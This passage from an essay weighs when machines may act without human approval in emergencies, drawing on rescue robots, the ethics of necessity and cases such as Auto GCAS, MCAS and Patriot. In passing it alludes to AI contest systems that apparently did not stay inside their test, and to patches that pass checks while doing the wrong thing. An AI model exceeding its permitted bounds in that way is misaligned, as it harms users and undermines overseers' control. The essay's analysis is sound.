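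Granting autonomy might lead to other deaths, so the argument also needs a moral premise about what rescuers owe, and to whom, before Step 5 amounts to a recommendation.

### Using a robot and letting it decide

In *Why It is Unethical NOT to Use Robots for Disasters* (2015), a post from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), Murphy argues that it is unethical not to use robots in disasters, largely because they save time. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, her team used unmanned marine vehicles to reopen a fishing port in four hours. Divers would have needed two weeks to cover the same area, and the wait for divers was more than six months, by which time the fishing cooperatives would have missed the salmon season. After the 2014 mudslides at Oso, in Washington State, drones supplied in seven hours the kind of data that normally takes two to four days to get from satellites.

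Murphy also cites a 1977 rule of thumb that saving one day in the first phase of a disaster can save up to 1,000 days by the end of reconstruction. She admits that social scientists dispute the numbers, and the claimed saving is so large that the rule deserves little weight. The port example is better evidence, though the account comes from the team itself.

Murphy's argument is a good one for owning robots and sending them in, but it supports autonomy only where most of the benefit would be lost if a pilot had to approve every action. At the port, a pilot with a video link could probably have approved every turn and still finished months before the divers. In the collapsed building, the robot would stop where it lost its signal, and almost all the benefit would disappear.

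The same goes for her comparison with penicillin. She likens people who fear futuristic AI to people who discover penicillin and then hold endless committee meetings about bacteria that might resist it a century later. That is a fair criticism of someone who would ground a piloted drone because of what AI may one day become, but a weaker reply to someone worried about an autonomous robot, which could bring down a wall today.

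### What the word "emergency" combines

People call a situation an emergency because of several features that often occur together, and these don't all support autonomy.

High stakes don't support it by themselves. As in the gully example, they favour whichever is more accurate, the person or the machine.

Urgency supports more autonomy only if the harm grows faster than people can answer the machine. A flood that is days away is urgent for everyone in its path, but the machine can wait two minutes for a coordinator's reply without adding to the harm.

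Lost communication is the strongest reason to give a machine more autonomy in an emergency, because people can't approve or supervise its actions without a link. But whether the link is lost may depend on the equipment. For example, a pilot can keep control of a robot through a cable, although the cable may snag.

Danger to responders is a reason to send a machine instead of a person. But a pilot can control the machine remotely from a safe place and still make every decision, so danger justifies autonomy only where the pilot's link to the machine is also down.

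An emergency can justify more autonomy when there are too many cases for people to handle, even if everyone is in contact. Suppose a control room receives 100 calls for help every hour, and each of its four coordinators can deal with 10 an hour. After five hours, 300 calls are waiting, and the next caller will wait seven and a half hours. If software could settle the 70 simplest calls each hour alone, the coordinators could keep up with the other 30. This supports letting software handle requests such as where to find drinking water, but it does not by itself justify letting software choose whom to save first.

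Emergencies also tend to be unfamiliar, which people arguing for autonomy often leave out. Learned components are less reliable in unfamiliar scenes, so this feature counts against autonomy unless people perform even worse. The table applies all six features to three cases.

| Feature | What it supports | Collapsed building, no radio link | Slow flood, working command centre | Evacuation order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
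| High stakes | Whoever is more accurate | Present | Present | Present |
| Urgency | Autonomy, if people answer too slowly | Present | Days remain | Depends on the hazard |
| Lost communication | Autonomy until the link returns | Present | Absent | Usually absent |
| Danger to responders | Using a robot | Present | Present in places | Little danger to those deciding |
| Too many cases | Autonomy for simple cases | Absent | Possible when reports pour in | Absent, since it is one decision |
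| Unfamiliarity | Caution | Present | Slight on a well-measured river | Varies |

In the collapsed building, the robot should be able to choose its own route, map the gaps and leave a radio beside anyone it finds. The fire service can still limit how long it works alone, for example by having it return every 20 minutes to deliver its map and get new orders. The case for letting it cut through a beam is much weaker, because a wrong cut could kill people who would otherwise have survived until morning.

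The flood has the highest stakes of the three if it threatens a city, yet it gives the least reason for autonomy. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review for the European Commission, concludes that AI can be effective in early warning, environmental monitoring and assessing damage from satellite images, so the command centre has good reason to use it for all of these. But if the water is two days away and an engineer needs ten minutes to approve opening a gate, letting the software open it without approval gains almost nothing. This could change within the hour if an embankment gave way or the command centre lost power.

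An evacuation order may be urgent, but the officials who can give it can usually be reached by phone. It also imposes a great deal on people whom the disaster hasn't affected. The University of Miami's *Normative Frameworks for Human Rights during Major Emergencies* (2016) gives the examples of people who have to leave their homes and jobs for long periods, and a doctor who has to stay in the danger zone instead of leaving with their family. Because an order, unlike a warning, changes what people are obliged to do, somebody with the authority to give it should have to answer for it. Software can send the warning while an official decides on the order. If there are only minutes to act, the official can decide in advance which readings will trigger the order.

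### What rescuers owe

The duty to rescue is one candidate for the missing moral premise. Tanguay-Renaud (2009), in *Making Sense of ‘Public’ Emergencies*, discusses T. M. Scanlon's version, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad if doing so requires only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Tony Honoré describes a duty that does not require rescuers to put themselves in danger. How much the duty requires therefore depends on the rescuer. A government gives up little by lending a few coastguard boats to save a sailor in a storm, but a windsurfer attempting the same rescue could drown.

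Robots extend this duty by reducing the sacrifice a rescue requires. A fire service may be right to keep its firefighters out of a building that is about to fall, but if it can send in a robot, it risks only the robot. Governments also owe more than passers-by do, because protecting people is part of their role. Tanguay-Renaud uses this to explain why so many people thought the American government, which had been responsible for maintaining the levees, had to rescue the inhabitants of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, almost regardless of the sacrifice involved.

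However, the duty to rescue concerns what rescuers must give up themselves, and it doesn't entitle them to endanger somebody else. If the robot might bring a wall down on a person in the next room, that person bears the danger while the fire service risks only a robot. Justifying that danger requires an argument from necessity.

Sorell thinks that when lives are at stake and there is no other way to save them, lying, stealing or resorting to violence can be permissible and sometimes obligatory, other things being equal. "No other way" is a demanding condition. If a fire service had a cable in its van that would let someone pilot the robot, it couldn't claim that letting the robot roam without a pilot was necessary.

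Sorell adds that an emergency excuses less if the rescuer's negligence caused it. Suppose the fire service had failed to maintain its radios. The people under the rubble need help just as badly, so sending the robot in alone may still be the best choice. But the service is to blame for having no better choice, and a successful rescue wouldn't excuse its neglect of the radios.

Pressure is a poor excuse for rescue services. In an earlier article, Sorell defended leniency towards governments that do their best in a crisis nobody else would have handled better. Tanguay-Renaud disagrees. He compares governments with police officers, who are trained and equipped for violent emergencies, and people rightly expect more composure and care from them than from anyone else. The comparison fits autonomy well, because the fire service could have decided months before the building fell, when nobody was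 in a hurry, what its robot may do alone.

### Different principles or different facts?

Philosophers disagree about whether emergencies change moral principles or only the facts they apply to. Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, thinks the principles themselves can change in the most extreme cases. He regards the ban on intentionally killing innocent people as absolute for individuals. But he thinks a government may override the ban in a "supreme emergency", when the survival of its political community is in imminent danger, because the looming disaster "devalues morality itself".

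Tanguay-Renaud has two main objections. First, if the community's survival is so important, it is unclear why only governments may go to such lengths to protect it. Second, communities are valuable because of what they do for the people in them, so a threat to a way of life couldn't justify killing innocent people if it put no innocent lives at risk. He allows that something like a global nuclear war might undermine ordinary moral rules, but thinks such cases are far too rare to be a model for anything else.

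Sorell argues for the other view, that conventional morality covers emergencies and the principles stay the same. Saving life always has priority, but people in peaceful and prosperous places seldom have to act on it. He worries about what he calls moral black holes, in which most people behave as if everything were permitted, but he thinks these are rare even in public emergencies.

In *The Norms of Crisis Government*, Lazar (2009) rejects the division between normal times and exceptions. She argues that people who justify emergency powers as exceptions free political leaders from moral constraint. She thinks refusing to justify such powers at all is little safer, because it endangers the order that protects people's rights.

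For decisions about autonomy, the view that only the facts change is the better guide. A collapsed building doesn't threaten the survival of a political community, so even Walzer's exception wouldn't apply to it. Waiting does more harm there and the baseline is worse, but the comparison of benefit with risk already includes both, so calling the situation an emergency adds nothing. A robot on a routine mine inspection may also have no radio link. If letting it choose its own route brings as much benefit and as little risk as in the collapsed building, it should have the same freedom.

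The word "emergency" has political effects. Rubenstein (2015), in *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action*, proposes that scholars study emergency claims instead of emergencies, asking who calls a situation an emergency, to which audience, and whether that audience agrees. She calls these claims "Janus-faced" because they serve both the weak and the powerful. One of her cases is gun violence in Chicago. In 2014, Jesse Jackson called it an "emergency state" and complained that the city had no plan for reconstruction, while the commentator Roland Martin urged the government to send in the National Guard.

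Rubenstein also argues that emergency claims discriminate against people whose situation is always bad. Suppose ambulances take 40 minutes to arrive all year in one district, but only for the week after an earthquake in another. During that week, patients in both districts face the same wait, but only the second district has an emergency to declare. An agency that allowed machines more autonomy whenever someone declared an emergency would help only the second district, while one that based the decision on waiting time would treat both alike.

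### Untested machines and people who can't consent

Critics of giving machines more autonomy in emergencies object that systems are least tested in those conditions. SAPEA's findings partly support them. AI does well at standardised tasks with plenty of data, which are typical of frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. It isn't yet well suited to new situations, situations without suitable training data, or moral trade-offs. Even a common disaster can be new to a particular system. A system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another with different sensors or hydrology.

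Defenders can reply that the machine only has to do better than the alternative, which may be no help at all. This reply works when the machine's failures leave people no worse off, as when the robot gets stuck in a dead end with no one behind it, but not when a failure adds harm. The machine can then do worse than nothing, and without tests nobody knows how often it will. The objection therefore counts heavily against letting the robot cut beams but only lightly against letting it explore.

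Another objection is that the people affected can't consent. *Artificial Intelligence and Unarmed Aerial Vehicles in Humanitarian Action* (Surber and Orend, 2020), Orend's interview with Surber, an adviser at the foundation ICT4Peace, explains why this is especially serious in humanitarian work. The people below the drone are suffering and vulnerable. The drone may collect data about their bodies and behaviour, and it treats them as data points, though their dignity may require that someone relate to them as human beings. In a war zone, they may also have learned that drones kill, so even one carrying medicine frightens them.

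Doctors treat unconscious patients without consent because almost any patient would agree if they could. Someone under a collapsed building would presumably agree to a robot search. But this presumption covers only the person who stands to gain, so it doesn't extend to a neighbour whose wall the robot might knock down. It also doesn't cover everything the agency might do with the recordings afterwards. Surber points out that humanitarian principles would forbid using such data for anything except the humanitarian situation, and asks whether aid organisations want that restriction, given how valuable data is.

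Many victims can also accept or refuse help themselves. If a conscious person waves the robot away, it should back off unless it has strong evidence that they have misunderstood. For hazards that return every year, an agency can ask residents in advance. People living on a flood plain could meet in the dry season to discuss whether drones may look through their windows to find people, and what should happen to the pictures. Some will still disagree with the decision, but they will have had a chance to influence it.

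### Emergencies that don't end

If calling a situation an emergency loosens the rules, anyone who wants looser rules has a reason to call it one. Scheppele (2023), in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government*, observes that governments typically make a great deal of new law during a crisis, and that emergencies are rarely the lawless gaps that theorists imagine. Threats, real or imaginary, alter the normal rules, especially when they persist. If the same thing happens with machines, the greater danger is that a police force will get a new rule for flying drones during a riot and keep it afterwards, rather than that it will fly them with no rules.

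The word "emergency" also covers situations of very different lengths. Mittiga, in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, disputes arguments by Lazar and Wallace against climate authoritarianism, and maintains that climate change is a genuine emergency that requires urgent action. He may well be right, but this emergency could last for generations. If being an emergency were enough to justify letting machines act without approval, climate change would justify letting them do so indefinitely.

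Tanguay-Renaud rejects the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's claim that necessity exists only where someone declares it. He argues that the claim is wrong, because whether a building has collapsed doesn't depend on what the government announces, and that it invites abuse. He still wants a formal declaration whenever a government departs from the existing legal order, so that the people affected know what has changed and those responsible for checking the government can do so.

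The best reply to this objection is to attach the permission to the features of the situation instead of the label. "The robot may choose its route while it has no signal" is much harder to stretch than "the robot may choose its route in an emergency", because anyone can check whether there was a signal. Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, which Tanguay-Renaud describes, partly does this. For a natural catastrophe, a pandemic or an industrial accident, it allows only listed measures closely tailored to the emergency, while in a war the government may do whatever it reasonably believes necessary or advisable. Features can be abused too. An agency that wants more autonomy for its software could leave posts in the control room empty and then report that it has more calls than its staff can handle. Sorell's point about negligence applies here too, since an overload that the agency created shouldn't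 give it the same permission.

### Trials on people in trouble

Crises can also become trials of unproven technology on people who are in no position to refuse. Surber thinks too little money and thought go into analysing the risks of new technologies compared with developing them. She therefore wants a strong presumption against using autonomous drones in humanitarian work until somebody has analysed the risks and the ethics. Until then, she thinks aid organisations should use them only where the drones are certain to cause little or no harm.

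Murphy argues almost the reverse, that robots won't get better at emergency response until professionals have and use them, because only then will there be a market and competition to improve them. Surber's presumption could also do harm by delaying a technology that works. Surber accepts that if a technology would help relieve suffering or protect lives with fewer resources, using it is, on the face of it, a humanitarian duty.

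Murphy's argument is about using robots and Surber's presumption is about autonomous ones, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A pilot can fly the drone while its software proposes actions that nobody carries out. Afterwards, the team can compare those proposals with what the pilot did, at no extra risk to the people below. This won't work for the robot inside the collapsed building, because it can't have a pilot, but the fire service can test that robot on a rubble course with dummies.

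An organisation that lets a machine act alone in a real disaster can ask whether it would do so even if it expected to learn nothing. Suppose a charity has a piloted drone and an autonomous one that drop food equally well. If it sends the autonomous one because its engineers need data, the people below bear a risk for the engineers' benefit. If no pilot can reach them and they would otherwise go hungry, the flight is a rescue, even if the engineers also learn from it. The charity should also ask whether it would fly the same drone over its own head office. Rubenstein warns that emergency politics often makes existing social hierarchies worse, which could happen here if the machines are tested in poor regions and then bought by rich ones once they work.

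### The limits the argument implies

The argument from emergency supports more autonomy only while its premises are true, so anyone who accepts it also has to accept limits on that autonomy.

The permission should be narrow. Step 2 covers only decisions that people can't make in time, such as the robot's route under the rubble. It doesn't cover when to bring in heavy machinery, because the fire chief can decide that. A disaster affecting a whole region may involve only a few dozen decisions that people can't make in time.

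The permission should also end when the reason for it is gone, such as when the signal returns or the queue of calls falls to a length that the coordinators can manage, even if the disaster continues for weeks. A fixed time limit is also useful, because otherwise the agency that finds the permission convenient will also judge whether the conditions for it still hold. The permission could lapse after 48 hours, for example, unless somebody outside the agency renews it.

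Step 4 is usually the least certain, which is a reason to begin with actions that people can undo. The robot can explore and leave supplies before anyone considers letting it move debris. People can use what it finds, such as whether its map matches the gaps, to judge how far to trust it with more. They may have to abandon this order if the air is running out, because a risky cut may be the only action left with any chance of success.

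Preparation is the limit with the widest effects on what an emergency can justify. Sorell writes of "domesticating" emergencies, or developing routines to contain familiar kinds of harm. Firefighters and the people who work in the buildings they protect rehearse for fires, so a hotel fire now does far less damage than it otherwise would. He argues that the worse an avoidable emergency is, the stricter the obligation to prevent or domesticate it. For a rescue robot, this means practising in rubble, agreeing in advance which actions it may take alone, and finding out where its signal fails. This preparation makes it safer for the robot to act alone, while also reducing the need for it to do so. For example, a fire service that finds a dead spot during a drill can buy a relay, so the pilot may be able to see what the robot sees when a building next collapses.

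## Which automatic systems already act when people are too slow?

Engineers and regulators can decide years in advance what a machine may do in the few seconds when nobody can respond. They have done this for fighter aircraft, bullet trains, defibrillators and light aircraft. There is rarely time to ask anyone in these cases, so the choice is mostly between letting the machine act and doing nothing.

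### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

Fighter pilots can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground when they get disoriented, concentrate too hard on a target, or black out because a hard turn drains blood from the brain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the US Air Force to prevent them. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

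Earlier systems only warned pilots. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that this wasn't enough because false alarms made pilots distrust the warnings, an unconscious pilot couldn't respond, and a disoriented one might respond wrongly.

An unnecessary pull-up could ruin a mission, so the designers had to find out how long Auto GCAS could wait before acting. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable waiting. The nuisance budget is the time between that point and the last moment when the aircraft can still clear the ground. If even a bold pilot would pull up at least 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment in a particular dive, a system that acts within those 1.5 seconds will rarely interrupt an alert pilot. Auto GCAS therefore doesn't need to detect unconsciousness, because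 an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The designers ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. This order makes sense because pilots who were often interrupted could switch the system off and lose its protection. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

Pilots also wanted to override it at any moment, and the test team at first allowed this. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that flight tests changed the team's mind, because an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet during a 0.3-second override. An aircraft descending at 200 metres per second falls about 200 feet in that time even if the pilot doesn't push its nose down further. The version in service still has an override, according to Lockheed Martin, but a confused pilot who used it could lose the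 system's protection.

Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one of these pilots, from an allied country, who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count and claims that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design target based on past accidents, so it isn't a success rate measured in service. The counts of aircraft and pilots saved leave out unnecessary pull-ups. They also can't show whether some pilots now fly closer to the ground because they expect the system to save them, a risk that Lyons and colleagues raise.

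Leaving the system out has also done harm. AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) relays a report that the US Navy and Marine Corps were about to install it on their F/A-18s and had admitted that it could have prevented several fatal crashes.

The same idea works less well in light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested a NASA version tuned for small aeroplanes. It prevented a crash in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily in over 30% of them, especially around airports, where the software mistook student pilots' touch-and-go landings and emergency landing practice for impending crashes. The system prevented crashes as well as the military version, but it won't be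 ready to take the controls until its makers reduce the false activations.

### Braking trains before the shaking arrives

An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave at roughly 6 kilometres per second, followed by a slower and much stronger one at about 3.5. Japan's bullet-train operators place seismometers along the coast and beside the tracks to detect earthquakes early. When the readings indicate a dangerous earthquake, the system cuts power to the overhead line and the trains brake automatically. The driver can't cancel this, and trains restart only after the control centre restores power and staff make any necessary checks.

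The warning time increases with distance from the source. At 100 kilometres, the strong wave arrives about 12 seconds after the weak one, but at 20 kilometres the gap is just over 2 seconds. If a train travelling at 270 km/h loses 2.7 km/h every second, it needs 100 seconds to stop. Twelve seconds of braking slows it only to about 238 km/h, but this removes 22% of the energy it would carry into a derailment.

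When the March 2011 earthquake struck Japan, JR East had more than 20 bullet trains running in the affected region. A coastal seismometer triggered the braking before the strongest shaking reached the line, and no train with passengers derailed. Braking was only part of the reason, since JR East had also strengthened its viaducts. In October 2004, an earthquake almost directly beneath a bullet train left hardly any time to brake, and the train derailed at about 200 km/h. Nobody aboard was injured.

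Earthquake alarms are sometimes false. In August 2013 the Japan Meteorological Agency, which runs the national public warning system, mistook noise from a seabed sensor for signs of a major earthquake. Trains stopped over a wide area, and passengers lost some time. If a stop before a real earthquake prevents 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop causes, braking is justified whenever the chance of a real earthquake is above about 0.1%, even if that means hundreds of false alarms for every real one.

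### Deciding whether to shock a heart

An automated external defibrillator treats ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping. A bystander attaches two pads to someone who has collapsed and isn't breathing normally, and the device analyses the heart's rhythm. If it finds fibrillation, or certain very fast rhythms, most models tell the bystander to press a button to deliver a shock. Fully automatic models warn everyone to stand clear and then deliver the shock without a button press. The bystander can prevent a shock by not pressing the button or by removing the pads, but can't make the device shock a heart whose rhythm it has classed as unsuitable.

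Under the American Heart Association's 1997 standard, automated defibrillators should detect more than 90% of clear cases of fibrillation and reject more than 99% of normal rhythms. Their reliability in practice also depends on bystanders attaching them only to people who have collapsed. If 300 of 1,000 such people are in fibrillation, a device that detects 90% of fibrillation and wrongly shocks 1% of the others gives 270 correct shocks and 7 wrong ones. If people attached it to anyone who felt faint, and only one in 1,000 was in fibrillation, it would give about 10 wrong shocks for every correct one.

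A shock can disturb a healthy heart, but someone in fibrillation will almost certainly die without one. *Outcomes of Rapid Defibrillation by Security Officers after Cardiac Arrest in Casinos* (Valenzuela et al., 2000) reports that, among people whose collapse was witnessed, 74% survived if they got a shock within three minutes, compared with 49% if it came later.

A randomised trial, *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2004), compared places such as shopping centres where volunteers had learned only resuscitation with places where they also had defibrillators. With defibrillators, 30 of 128 people survived, compared with 15 of 107 without them. This is stronger evidence than a list of rescues because it includes the people who died and compares defibrillators with resuscitation by trained volunteers rather than with no help.

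### A light aircraft that lands itself

In October 1999 a Learjet flew on for almost four hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed in South Dakota and killed all six people on board. The Air Current, an aviation news service, says this accident directly inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which flies a light aircraft to an airport and lands it.

Anyone on board can activate Garmin's Emergency Autoland by pressing a button, and it can also activate itself after a loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight or a long period without input from the pilot, according to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a notice from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. The system allows up to ten seconds to cancel a manual activation and two minutes to cancel an automatic one, and a pilot can disconnect it at any time afterwards. It broadcasts a distress call and, according to the *Emergency Autoland Overview*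 from the FAA, the US regulator, gives controllers 25 seconds to move other aircraft before it turns towards an airport.

Its limits would be unacceptable on an ordinary flight. It can't detect other aircraft, doesn't respond to collision-avoidance alerts, and will land even if something is blocking the runway. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on until the signal returns. If these limits meant a 5% chance of a fatal accident, using the system would still be far better than near-certain death when the only pilot is unconscious and nobody else can fly. But it would be 5,000 times as dangerous as leaving the landing to a healthy pilot with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident.

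Garmin Autoland's only confirmed use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that a twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. The system engaged, wrongly broadcast "pilot incapacitation", and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA confirming that the system activated.

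The operator's chief executive said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming and no explanation for the pressure loss. They monitored it and were ready to take over. He also said they couldn't use only some of its functions and fly the rest themselves. The flight showed that Autoland can complete a landing in difficult conditions, but it didn't test the situation that justifies the system, in which nobody aboard can correct it.

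Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one real activation. Garmin described it as the first use "from start-to-finish" in an emergency, so pilots may have cancelled other activations. One success is weak evidence that Autoland is reliable, because a system that failed 19 times in 20 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to come mainly from its test flights.

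### Patriot and the aircraft it mistook for missiles

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles, shot down two aircraft from their own side. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and that the aircraft's friendly-identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew, who had little contact with other units, fired in what they believed was self-defence. On 2 April, another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

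In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force reviewed how the Patriot missile defense system had performed in Iraq. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which encouraged automation bias. Such procedures suit a heavy missile attack, and US weapons policy still allows supervised systems to defend against attacks that are too fast for people to respond to. But there were few enemy missiles over Iraq. The task force counted nine that Patriot engaged, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

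With 41,000 friendly flights, even a very small error rate was enough to kill people. A system that misclassified one flight in 20,000 would shoot down about two friendly aircraft. Many of the flights never came within range of a battery, so the error rate per aircraft observed was probably higher than that.

The Patriot air-defense system had no trigger that could distinguish rare enemy missiles from common friendly aircraft reliably enough for an irreversible action. Operators could refuse to fire, but they had very little time to decide and almost no independent information. Data from another radar tracking the same aircraft might have helped them more than an easier way to stop the system from firing.

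### MCAS and the sensor nobody checked

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to its 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. If a pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still read high, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

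On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew cut the electrical power to the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

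An override therefore existed on both flights, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the Lion Air crew didn't know what system they were trying to counteract. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

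MCAS acted without independent confirmation of its trigger. Each push was small and reversible, like each of Friday's postponements in the Electric Elves experiment, but nothing limited their total. The benefit was also modest, since MCAS corrected the feel of the controls in situations that airline pilots seldom meet. If a false activation does 1,000 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should act only when the probability that activation is correct exceeds 99.9%, compared with 0.1% for the railway. One sensor couldn't provide that certainty. The redesign that the FAA approved in 2020 compares both sensors, allows only one activation for each high reading, and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it.

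### Software that repairs software

In the final of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, unaided systems found 54 of 63 flaws planted in widely used open-source software. They also had to repair the flaws, and Ghanem reports that they produced accepted patches for 68% of the planted flaws they found. They discovered another 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

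This task is much broader than braking a train, because a program can go wrong in countless ways. Autonomy was still acceptable because computers could check the results. A system could prove it had found a flaw by supplying an input that made the program fail, which the organisers could confirm by running the program. They could check a patch by running the same input again and confirming that the program still passed its ordinary tests. A wrong answer lost points but did not take down anyone's website.

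Testing a patch catches only the mistakes that the tests cover. Suppose a mail program crashes when an attachment has a very long name. A patch that rejects every attachment with a long name stops the crash and passes all the tests, unless one of them uses such a name. If none does, customers will find the mistake later, when their invoices disappear. Ghanem makes a related point, that code can pass every check against its specification even when the specification is wrong.

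The contest's organisers also knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could see that the systems had missed nine. The owner of a live system who is told of 18 real flaws doesn't know whether 2 or 200 remain. Live systems can also have attackers who adapt to the defence, users who depend on undocumented behaviour, and machines that can't stop for an update. The contest's results don't measure how well the software would cope with any of these. Errors in a contest do little harm only if the systems stay inside the test, as the Hugging Face incident showed a year later.

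Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow: the consequences of an error, reversibility, time pressure, how easily someone can verify the result, and exposure to attackers. By these criteria, a company could reasonably let such a system search a copy of its code overnight and write patches. Installing the patches on a hospital's servers is a separate decision, and the hospital could start with one machine that it can restore.

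### Which conditions the successes share

The table compares the seven cases.

| System | Narrowness of task | Reliability of trigger | Cost of a false activation | Reversibility | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | One manoeuvre | High in fighters; poor in the light-aircraft version | An interrupted manoeuvre | Pilot resumes in seconds | Yes, but using it can remove the protection |
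| Earthquake braking | Stopping trains | Some false alarms | A delay | Trains restart after checks | Not by the driver |
| Defibrillator | Shock or no shock | High once a person has checked for collapse | A possible injury to the heart | A shock can't be undone | A person can prevent a shock but not force one |
| Autoland | One landing, with a choice of airport | Reliable for pressure loss; can misjudge the pilot's condition | A diversion and some danger to other aircraft | Pilot can take over before landing | Yes, at any time |
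| AI Cyber Challenge | Broad, but with checkable results | High for failures that a computer can reproduce | Lost points | Organisers can discard a patch | None during the contest |
| Patriot | Identifying and destroying targets | Too low with so many friendly aircraft | Deaths | None | Yes, with seconds to decide |
| MCAS | One movement of the tail | Dependent on one sensor | Loss of control | Reversible at first, then not | Yes, but the first crew didn't know about MCAS |

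Patriot and MCAS both failed even though people could override them, while automatic train controls succeed without giving the driver an override. A narrow task doesn't guarantee success either, since MCAS had one of the narrowest on the list. It helps if an action can be reversed, but defibrillators save lives even though their shocks can't be.

The difference is clearer in an extension of Horvitz's comparison between acting and doing nothing. As before, let B be the benefit of acting when action is needed and C the harm of acting when it isn't. Let q be the share of cases in which action is needed, s the chance that the system detects such a case, and f the chance that it acts in a case where it shouldn't. Automatic action is better than doing nothing if

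$$s\,q\,B > f\,(1-q)\,C$$

Each successful system has at least one favourable term. Earthquake braking has a small C. The defibrillator has a large q because a bystander checks the patient. Auto GCAS keeps f low by waiting until an alert pilot would have acted, and Autoland has a very large B when nobody aboard can fly. In the AI Cyber Challenge, automatic checks lowered f and the contest setting lowered C. Among the failures, Patriot combined a very small q with a very large C, so even a low f did great harm. MCAS had a modest B and a very large C, and its reliance on a single sensor made f too high.

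The formula compares acting with doing nothing, so it can't show that autonomy is better than every alternative. Patriot's interceptions may well have outweighed its two mistakes, for example, but better identification could have kept the interceptions and avoided at least some of the mistakes.

These conditions only partly apply to open-ended work. An agent told to keep a company's website running might restart a server, delete old files, change a password or email a supplier. Each action has its own B, C and f, and testing one shows little about the others. Nobody can list every situation in which the agent might act, so an overall f would be mostly a guess. The company can still allow narrow actions that resemble the successes. For example, it could let the agent disconnect a server that is sending out customer data, if reconnecting it is easy, and undo a change that has just made the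 site fail.

Autoland comes closest to open-ended work among the physical systems because it has to choose a destination and a route. Its designers simplified the choice by restricting it to airports with a published satellite approach. Controllers also clear other aircraft out of its way, whereas an agent working across the internet can't count on everyone else to make way for it.

The successful systems also had time to become reliable. Engineers researched Auto GCAS for almost three decades, even though it performs a single manoeuvre in aircraft whose performance they knew very well. The developers of a software agent may replace its underlying model several times a year, and every replacement can change how often the agent acts wrongly. The company would therefore have to repeat its tests before letting the new version disconnect anything.

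## What has autonomy achieved in disaster response?

Auto GCAS and the bullet trains' brakes became reliable by repeating one simple action in conditions that engineers knew well. Rescue robots can't do the same because every collapsed building is different. A person still steers most of the robots that enter one. The best results for autonomy in disaster response therefore come from contests and tests on archived pictures, where mistakes do little harm.

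### Why people still steer rescue robots

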